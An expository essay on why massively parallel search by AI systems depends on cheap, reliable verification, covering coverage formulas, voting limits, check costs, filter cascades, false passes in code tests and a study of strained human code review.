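# Cheap verification as a condition for massively parallel search

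## What the claim says and where it comes from

Parallel search is the practice of making many attempts at a problem at once and keeping one that works. It is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt works. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses sudoku and diets as examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). If a thousand people each hand in a completed sudoku, a program on a laptop can check them all in under a second, confirming that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place. If the same thousand people each propose a diet, checking is much slower. Wei's example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes a moment to write down, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years. Running a thousand trials at the same time would still take years, and would require a thousand groups of volunteers.

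The contrast illustrates the claim that massively parallel search needs checks that are reliable and use few resources, and that without them extra attempts soon stop helping. The claim directly affects forecasts of AI progress, because a company that has one AI system that can do research can run thousands of copies of it.

### Generate and test

A *candidate* is one proposed solution, such as a filled grid, a program, a proof or a training method. A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, such as a program, an experiment, another model or a person. A *check* is one use of a verifier on one candidate. The simplest way to combine these is called generate-and-test. A proposer writes a batch of N candidates, the verifier checks each one, and the searcher keeps the first that passes or the one with the highest score. If none passes, the searcher gives up or tries another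 batch, possibly using the results of the last one. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced new mathematical results, as a clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. The verifier only has to confirm that no two of the eleven overlap and measure the hexagon around them.

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. *Selection* is the choice of which candidate to keep. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, coverage is 63% with a thousand candidates and more than 99% with five thousand. A searcher with a perfect verifier returns a correct answer that often, while one who cannot tell the candidates apart picks at random and is right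 one time in a thousand, however many candidates there are. With an imperfect verifier, the chance of returning a correct answer is coverage multiplied by the chance of picking a correct candidate when there is one. If coverage is 63% and the second chance is 50%, the result is about 32%. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* (2026), a review of evidence on how to divide resources in AI systems, recommends measuring all three quantities separately for this reason.

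Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, studied language models that answer the same question many times, and concluded that the bottleneck "is recognizing a right answer, not generating one". Voting among the answers helps only when the model's most common answer is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between coverage, which the proposer supplies, and the extra signal needed to select an answer, which can come from running the code or checking the proof, for example.

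Whether a check is "cheap" depends on how much compute or money, waiting time and human attention it takes, and a check can take little of one and a lot of another. Training a large model to see whether a new method helps costs a great deal of money and takes weeks, but it needs little human attention. Refereeing a mathematical proof uses almost no compute but takes several days of a scarce expert's attention. These requirements also grow differently with the number of checks. A thousand checks cost a thousand times as much money as one, but they can all finish together if they run in parallel and somebody pays for the machines. They also need a thousand times as much attention, and no laboratory can hire a thousand more experts overnight.

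Reliability is separate from all of these. A suite of software tests may run in seconds and still pass a program with a bug that no test covers. A long, careful diet trial is slow and expensive but gives few false passes.

### Sutton, Wei and Karpathy

The idea is older than language models. In November 2001, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), posted *Verification, The Key to AI* on his web page. The piece argued that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself (Sutton, 2001). If people have to do the checking, the system cannot grow beyond what they can monitor. Sutton's examples of success were search programs. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, needed no rules about which moves to make, because its search tree showed where each move led. But Sutton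 noted that Deep Blue could not check the function it used to score positions, which human experts had tuned, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function as it played.

In a companion note written the day before, Sutton (2001) pointed out that checking a statement takes much more than making one. "There is a book on the table" is seven words long, but checking it involves seeing, reaching and lifting. A robot may have a good routine for getting to the lunchroom but none for telling whether it has arrived. To check whether something is a chair, he proposed simply trying to sit on it and measuring the success. Sutton was thinking of one machine maintaining its own knowledge and did not consider the number of attempts. His remark about human monitoring is the part that also applies to a thousand machines.

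Wei gave the idea its current form. His "verifier's law" holds that the more easily anyone can check the results of a task, the more easily AI can learn to do it. He calls the relation "proportional", and he breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: a check takes a few seconds;
- scalability: many checks can run at once;
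- low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a bare pass or fail cannot.

Speed and scalability reduce the time and resources needed for checking, while low noise and agreement on what counts as correct make it more reliable. Continuous reward helps because a graded score on a failed candidate can inform the choice of the next one. Wei cites the record of AI benchmarks as evidence, since most are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wei himself observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. He also uses "proportional" loosely and offers no measurement of the relationship.

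Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, reached a similar view in the same year. His *Verifiability* (2025) argues that the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task in the 1980s was whether somebody could specify the steps, and that it is now whether somebody can verify the result. The system must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. His examples of what can be verified include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. Watch time is easy to count, but it does not establish whether viewers were glad they watched.

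Wei and Karpathy both write about what AI can learn through training, which differs from what parallel search can find. Training uses checks on many problems to change the model, with the aim of giving it skill on problems it has not met. Search can leave the model unchanged, and it ends with a single success on a single problem. Wei notes that right-or-wrong marks become a continuous reward when averaged over many examples, but a searcher with one unsolved problem and only failures so far gets an average of zero. A check that takes a day is too slow for training that needs millions of them, but it may work well for a search through two hundred candidates. A trained skill may also carry over to tasks that have no verifier, a possibility Karpathy describes as "fingers crossed", whereas a searcher without a verifier can only pick at random. So the verifier's law could hold for a task on which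 parallel search fails, or the reverse.

Easy verification is also not enough by itself to make massively parallel search work. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of recovering two thousand-digit primes from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. There are about 4 × 10^996 primes of that length, so even a million times as many guessers would almost certainly fail.

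In March 2026 Karpathy stated the claim for search itself. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he wrote that a swarm of AI agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient *proxy*, a measurement used in place of the result one cares about. His example of a proxy was training a smaller network. His condition covers only how efficient the evaluation is, and he left open whether the small network is a reliable guide to the large one.

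### Is checking easier than solving?

If checking were nearly always easier than solving, most problems would resemble the sudoku, and the diet would be an exception. People who believe this often cite computational complexity theory. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are outside P, which would make them quick to check but slow to solve.

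Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a much broader claim from practical experience. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, called this a very general principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and extended it to research on making AI safe. The claim matters a lot to both because people who can check such research more easily than they can do it have a reason to delegate it to AI systems.

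John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the analogy with NP begs the question. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy can show at most that checking is easier than solving among those problems. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a computer program that halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. He also gives everyday examples, such as keyboards, refrigerators and desk chairs. A buyer sees at once that a chair holds him up, but not that it will give him a sore neck, because he does not know to look for that. Wentworth thinks software is also hard to check, because writing out exactly what a program should do, in a language that a formal checker accepts, tends to take about as much work as writing the program.

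One decent reply is that a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This works well for a customer who wants one sound product, but less well for a search, because it discards every candidate too obscure to check, and the best one may be among them. Another reply is that finding a security hole is hard, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is usually easy. The sceptic answers that confirming holes one at a time never establishes that none are left.

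Whether a parallel search is worthwhile, though, depends on the total effort of checking its candidates, while the dispute is largely about the effort of checking one solution relative to solving the problem. Suppose an expert needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem and 10 hours to check a proposed solution, so that checking is a hundred times easier. If one candidate in a thousand is correct, the expert will have to check a thousand on average to find a correct one. That takes 10,000 hours, ten times as long as solving the problem unaided. So Christiano could be entirely right about research and development, and a large search could still be a waste of time.

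Theoretical results don't settle the question in general either. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers an untrusted party, the prover, who claims to have found a rule for classifying data whose error rate is close to the lowest that any rule of a given class can reach. The paper compares how many random data points a verifier needs to test this claim with how many are needed to learn a good rule from scratch. If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, the verifier needs very few, because it can count mistakes on a modest sample whose size does not depend on how complicated the class is. Otherwise, the verifier also has to find out how low an error rate the class allows, since a rule that errs 15% of the time may be excellent for its class or rather poor.

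Sometimes the prover can help. Suppose the rules being considered each answer "no" below some cut-off and "yes" above it. The prover points to a stretch of low values that holds a tenth of all the data, labelled "yes", and a stretch of higher values that holds another tenth, labelled "no". Any cut-off gets at least one of these stretches entirely wrong, so every such rule errs at least 10% of the time, and the verifier only has to confirm the two proportions. For rules that combine d such cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that verifying a rule to within about twice the lowest possible error takes on the order of √d data points, while learning takes on the order of d. When d is 10,000, that is 100 data points against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For another class, made of randomly chosen functions, they prove that verifying takes as many data points as learning, up to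 a logarithmic factor, whatever the prover sends.

In that last case, it is hard to establish that a rule is near the best possible, though estimating its error rate remains easy. A searcher who only wants something better than the current best often doesn't need to know how close it is to the best possible, so the result is less damaging to parallel search than it first appears. Checking can also be made easier. Wei points out that once an answer key or a good set of test cases has been prepared, every later check is quick.

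### Copies of researchers

A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but once a company has built an AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. A hundred times as many researchers would not necessarily bring a hundred times the progress.

Kahn reports that in Karpathy's own test, a single AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. It identified them with short training runs, each judged by one number at the end. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent worked along a single path, but Karpathy wants the next version to have many agents exploring at once, "to emulate a research community" rather than one PhD student.

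More copies certainly produce more candidates, but whether they can also do more checks depends on what a check requires. If it requires only reading and reasoning, the copies can do that too, so checking capacity grows along with the number of proposals. If it requires a training run, the copies compete for the same chips. A cluster with room for 100 experiments a day tests 100 ideas a day, whether 100 copies propose them or 100,000, and the larger group helps only by choosing better ideas or inventing tests that need less compute. How far copying would speed up AI research thus depends partly on what share of its ideas can be tested with little compute. Wentworth draws an optimistic conclusion from his pessimism about checking. He reasons that if users cannot easily tell poor software from good, a great deal of poor software must still be in use, and he expects AI systems that write numerical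 algorithms better than people do to improve efficiency by several factors of ten.

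## How many attempts are worth making at a given price per check

A laboratory with thousands of copies of an AI researcher can produce more candidates than it can afford to check. How many it should produce and check depends on each candidate's chance of being correct, the cost of producing and checking it, and the value of a success.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, 100 attempts give 63% coverage and 500 give 99%. Returns diminish because an extra attempt helps only if all the others failed. The first attempt adds one percentage point to coverage, the 101st adds 0.37 and the 501st adds less than 0.01.

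It is fair to assume that a language model's repeated answers to the same question are independent, because it draws each answer afresh. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small model answered 500 maths problems 256 times each. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at 0.0007.

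The bigger difficulty is that the searcher rarely knows p. Suppose a model either solves a problem 2% of the time or never solves it, and both are equally likely. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 attempts now give 43% coverage instead of 63%, and 500 give 50% instead of 99%. After several hundred failures, the model probably cannot solve the problem at all, and further attempts are nearly worthless. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage calculated from an average success rate is too high whenever the true rate varies.

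### Problems of unequal difficulty

People make the same error when they apply the formula to a whole set of problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The model solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. The success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

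Coverage of a mixed set of problems keeps growing with more attempts, though slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests for checking the fixes, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. For some models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly constant amount to coverage over several orders of magnitude.

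A made-up set of problems shows how this can happen. A quarter of them have a success rate of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

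Within each quarter of the problems, coverage rises sharply once the number of attempts, N, passes 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Across the whole set, each further gain of 23 to 25 percentage points takes ten times as many attempts, because the easier problems are already solved and p is ten times lower for the next group.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the share of problems left unsolved after N attempts follows a power law, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. This happens at large N if the density of problems with success rate p per attempt is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. Using data from Brown and colleagues on 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the chance of failure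 fell exponentially on each problem while the average followed a power law.

On a single problem with p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve the chance of having no solution. Progress across a set of problems can be much slower. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimated b at 0.34 for a small Llama model on 164 programming problems. At that value, halving the share of problems still unsolved takes 7.7 times as many attempts in total. More attempts don't help at all if the model has no chance of solving a problem. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family of open research models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none succeeded.

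Switching some attempts to a different model helps only if the second model does better on the problems the first still fails. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems. This is a reason to expect less from a thousand copies of one AI researcher than from a thousand researchers with different training, though two small models on school competition problems are weak evidence about research.

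A searcher can also use failures to decide when to move on. Meir and colleagues model the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. After n failures at a problem, the expected success rate of the next attempt is α/(α + β + n). If α is 1 and β is 99, this starts at 1%, drops to 0.5% after 100 failures, and reaches 0.1% after 900. They prove that a searcher with a large pool of problems, who wants to solve as many as possible with a fixed number of independent attempts, should try each problem once, discard the solved ones and repeat. On SWE-bench Lite, this reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each problem until it was solved. The savings are so large partly because the baseline is poor, since a searcher who never gives up can spend the whole budget on one impossible problem.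 The rule also doesn't help a laboratory that needs the answer to one particular question.

### What voting can do without a verifier

High coverage leads to solved problems only if something can pick out the correct candidate. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues measured coverage of 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. The largest improvement from any of these methods between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

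Voting stops improving after enough attempts because the winner settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost never be right. If the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the vote will almost always be right. Bay and Yearick call the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct the "modal ceiling", because voting cannot do better than this however many attempts it uses.

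On the 500 maths problems described above, coverage reached 88% with 256 attempts, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the problems that voting solved, the correct answer won only because the wrong attempts were split among different answers. On easier, grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached full coverage and voting levelled off at 87%.

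A searcher who can only choose answers by majority vote should stop after a few dozen attempts, even if attempts are almost free. A better verifier could raise that limit. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, so a good verifier would have had valid solutions to recognise.

### Adding prices

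Suppose a reliable verifier exists, but each check has a price. Verifiers that err need separate treatment. Let g be the cost of generating a candidate and v the cost of checking it, so each attempt costs g + v. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the expected cost per success is (g + v)/p.

If generating a candidate costs g = $1, checking it costs v = $10, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, a success costs $1,100 on average. Making generation ten times cheaper lowers that only to $1,010, and even free generation would leave it at $1,000. Making checks ten times cheaper instead lowers it to $200. The same holds for a fixed budget B, which buys B/(g + v) attempts, or B/(g + kv) if the searcher checks each candidate k times, as in Iyengar's version.

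| Generating one candidate | Checking one candidate | Cost per success | Coverage for $1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | $1,100 | 63% |
| $0.10 | $10 | $1,010 | 66% |
| $1 | $1 | $200 | 99.6% |

Unlike cheaper candidates, better ones reduce the number of checks needed per success. Doubling p to 2% halves the cost per success to $550. A searcher who could double p by spending more on each candidate would break even at $12 per candidate, twelve times the original price. So when checks are expensive, extra AI labour is more useful for thinking through each candidate than for producing more of them.

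Brown and colleagues report generation prices from 2024. On the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue by a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These totals exclude the cost of the automatic tests used to check the attempts. The cheap model needed 1,500 checks and the expensive one 300, so the cheap model would have cost more overall if each check had cost more than about 3.4 cents. Using a human reviewer instead of the tests would have eliminated its cost advantage.

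### When to stop

A searcher should add attempts until the expected gain from one more falls below g + v, the cost of generating and checking it. How to apply this rule depends on what the searcher knows and whether the attempts run one after another.

Suppose a success is worth $10,000, generating an attempt costs g = $1, and checking it costs v = $10. If p is known to be 1% and the attempts run one at a time, each attempt has an expected gain of $100 and costs $11, so the searcher should continue until one succeeds. The search would be worth starting for any prize above $1,100. If p is uncertain, the expected gain shrinks with each failure, so cheaper checks can justify a much longer search. With the Beta distribution used earlier (α = 1, β = 99), the expected gain falls below $11 after 810 failures, and the searcher should then stop. Making generation ten times cheaper extends the search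 to about 890 failures, while making checks ten times cheaper extends it to about 4,900.

If all the attempts must start together, the searcher has to choose N in advance. The last attempt then adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to coverage. At the original prices and a known p of 1%, its expected value stays above $11 up to 220 attempts. Cheaper generation raises that limit to 229, and cheaper checks raise it to 390. The increases are modest because coverage at 220 attempts is already 89%, which leaves only 11 percentage points to gain.

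Starting all the attempts at once is also wasteful, because some turn out to be unnecessary. The table compares three ways of making up to 220 attempts when each attempt takes a day and the searcher stops at the end of the first day that produces a success.

| Attempts per day | Average duration | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 days | $979 | 89% |
| 10 | 9 days | $1,024 | 89% |
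| 220 | 1 day | $2,420 | 89% |

Making ten attempts a day instead of one finishes the search almost ten times sooner and costs only 5% more. Going from ten to 220 a day saves another eight days but more than doubles the cost, so it makes sense only if those eight days are worth about $1,400. The table leaves out anything the searcher might learn from one day's failures, which would favour the slower plans.

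Many candidates vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) sketches this case with Martin Weitzman's "Pandora's box" problem from economics. A searcher has n ideas of unknown value and can pay c to learn the value of any one. The best strategy is to keep checking until some idea is worth more than a threshold σ. At this threshold, the expected improvement from another check equals its cost, so E[max(X − σ, 0)] = c, where X is the value of an unchecked idea.

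Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. If a check costs $2, the threshold is $80, and it takes five checks on average to find an idea above it. If a check costs 2 cents, the threshold is $98 and the average is fifty checks. Making checks a hundred times cheaper therefore justifies only ten times as many. Cunningham's main claim is that a larger supply of ideas and cheaper checks make each other more valuable, which holds in this example. Going from five ideas to fifty raises the expected value of the search, after paying for checks, by about $4 when a check costs $2 and by about $14 when it costs 2 cents. He calls the model "very hasty", and it treats ideas as free, but the result that matters for copies of researchers is that a large supply of new ideas is worth less when checks are more expensive.

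All these calculations need an estimate of p, which usually has to come from a pilot. Iyengar compared several fixed rules for dividing a budget, such as always using the strongest model, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. In at least one setting, each rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best division in hindsight. A planner that first measured success rates and verifier errors on a small set of problems with known answers came within 0.8 points of that best division.

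### A cheap filter before an expensive test

A searcher can avoid most of the expensive checks by running a cheaper one first, an arrangement called a cascade. Drug developers, for instance, test compounds in a dish before they test them in people.

In the earlier example, with g = $1, v = $10 and p = 1%, adding a filter that costs 50 cents per candidate and passes 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones cuts the cost per success from $1,100 to $287. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 are correct and 990 are wrong. The filter passes 9 correct and 99 wrong, so 108 go on to the expensive test. Generation costs $1,000, filtering $500 and testing $1,080, which comes to $2,580 for 9 successes.

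The filter does not have to be very good, but it does have to tell correct candidates from wrong ones. If it passed half of the correct candidates, a success would still cost just $508. A filter that passed 10% of correct and wrong candidates alike would raise the cost to $2,500, because the searcher would have to generate ten times as many candidates for each success and pay to filter them all.

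A cascade also makes cheap generation more valuable. Making generation ten times cheaper saves 8% of the cost of a success without the filter and 35% with it, because generation is a much larger share of the total cost when there is a filter. This is probably the best reply to the worry that thousands of AI researchers would just queue for the same expensive experiments. If they can find filters that predict the results of those experiments, even crudely, having so many researchers becomes more useful. But a filter may reject unusual candidates, and the correct one may be unusual. If the filter rejects it, the searcher keeps paying for new candidates and never tests the right one.

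Cascades of generators work in a similar way. Meir and colleagues recommend running a small model on every problem first and sending only the unsolved ones to a larger model.

### Human review as a fixed capacity

The supply of human reviewers is nearly fixed over a few months, so a team can check only so many candidates a day, just as a cluster can run only so many experiments. Extra candidates wait or go unreviewed.

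*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when AI tools gave human reviewers much more work at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

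Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so the number with such comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review therefore behaved much like a fixed capacity per person.

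After the order, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. For pull requests that received a commented review, the 90th-percentile completion time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

Output still grew beyond what the human reviewers could handle because the company let more pull requests skip human review. Each active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, and the company merged most of them. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company later began to approve some changes automatically.

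Quality did not visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers' follow-up changes were no more likely to be bug fixes, relative to new features, after an AI-written change than after other changes. These measures are coarse, and He and colleagues point out that they miss unreverted defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. The skipped reviews may have been mostly unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to show.

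It is also uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused, since developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for other firms, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

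The company could check less because most of its candidates were good enough to use. It merged 91% of pull requests before the increase and 85% afterwards. At those rates, skipping a review usually does no harm. But in a search where only one candidate in a hundred is correct, a searcher who accepts a candidate without checking it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

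## Wrong candidates that pass the check

Most verifiers make mistakes. A *false pass* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a *false rejection* is a correct candidate that it rejects. Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no verifier: s, the share of correct candidates it accepts, and f, the share of wrong candidates it accepts.

Suppose that p, the chance that a candidate is correct, is 1%, and that the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong, so the verifier accepts 100 correct candidates and 99 wrong ones. It judges 99% of all candidates correctly, yet an accepted candidate has only about a 50% chance of being correct. In general, a share ps of all candidates is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes, so the chance that an accepted candidate is correct is

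ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If f is 0.1% instead of 1%, the verifier accepts about 10 wrong candidates along with the 100 correct ones, and the chance that an accepted candidate is correct rises to 91%.

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts, N. A searcher who keeps generating candidates until one passes will eventually have an accepted candidate, but it is no more likely to be correct if it passed on the thousandth attempt than on the third. Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a correct candidate after N attempts, when the searcher picks at random among those that passed. It is the formula above multiplied by 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one candidate passes. The table uses p = 1% and s = 1.

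| Attempts | Coverage | Correct result if f = 1% | Correct result if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 91% |

With ten attempts, the verifier's mistakes hardly matter, because usually nothing passes. With a thousand, at least one candidate is almost certainly correct, but the searcher with the worse verifier still returns a wrong one half the time. False passes also make a search look faster than it is. When f is 1%, it takes 50 attempts on average for a candidate to pass, compared with 100 with a perfect verifier.

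The rarer correct solutions are, the lower the verifier's false-positive rate has to be. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f, where p is the share of candidates that are correct, s is the chance that a correct candidate passes, and f is the chance that a wrong one passes. If solutions become ten times rarer, f has to fall about tenfold to keep the odds the same. For 90% of accepted candidates to be correct, f can be at most about one in 900 when p is 1%, and one in 90,000 when p is 0.01%. A rate that low is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that f is below one in 90,000, somebody would have to run the verifier on about 270,000 candidates known to be wrong and see none pass.

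### When false rejections are more than a cost

If f is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, even if the verifier rejects many correct ones. A verifier that accepts only a tenth of the correct candidates makes the search ten times longer but does no other harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating more candidates compensates for these rejections but not for false passes.

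When f is above zero, a lower s also makes accepted candidates less reliable, because the odds that they are correct depend on s/f. A stricter check still makes them more reliable if it cuts f by a larger factor than s. In the first example, a check that rejected half the correct candidates but passed only 0.1% of the wrong ones would raise the chance that an accepted candidate is correct from 50% to 83%. The search would take an average of 167 attempts to produce a pass, instead of 50.

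Discarding low-rated candidates may lower the success rate when a searcher has only a few attempts. Iyengar studied a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. Discarding the fixes that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some good fixes were discarded and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best plan used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

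More attempts don't help if the verifier rejects every correct candidate. Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this happens in practice, but software tests can come close to doing so. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not, and in 18.8% they covered functions that it did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description does not mention, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to include a function with that name.

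The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set because the engineers chose tasks that the model had trouble with. The flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the 500. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen some of the material in training.

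False rejections also do lasting damage when a verifier discards unfinished solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, write solutions to maths problems one step at a time. In one set of experiments, the model proposed eight continuations of each surviving path at every step, and a verifier kept the eighth it rated highest. They compared this guided search with plain sampling of the same number of complete solutions.

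With one solution per problem, the guided search did better, by more than 20 percentage points in one setting. Plain sampling overtook it somewhere between 4 and 16 solutions, and at 32 it led by about 5 to nearly 30 points, depending on the benchmark and the verifier. Its lead was generally larger on harder problems, where the guided search should have been most useful. These comparisons measure coverage, so the searcher would still need a verifier to pick out the correct solutions. For one of the two kinds of verifier, Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of the guided search's failures, the model had produced a workable partial solution at some step, but the verifier had discarded all such paths.

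### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues measured false passes in code using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks in which each task has a few unit tests. They used these original tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct if it also passed the much larger set of tests that other researchers had written for that task. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task with each model. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones. They included Meta's Code Llama and Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

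Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when weaker models had written them. For many of the weaker models, a program that had passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring them up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. One program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would probably remove a good deal of it.

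Stroebl and colleagues then scored each search: 1 point for returning a correct program, a penalty for returning a wrong one, and nothing if no program passed. Even with no deduction for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a 4-point penalty, it was 5 or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. For some models, including Code Llama, false passes increased slowly and the best number was much higher when the penalty was low. They don't say what penalty is realistic, and it must differ greatly between a bank's login page and a script run only once.

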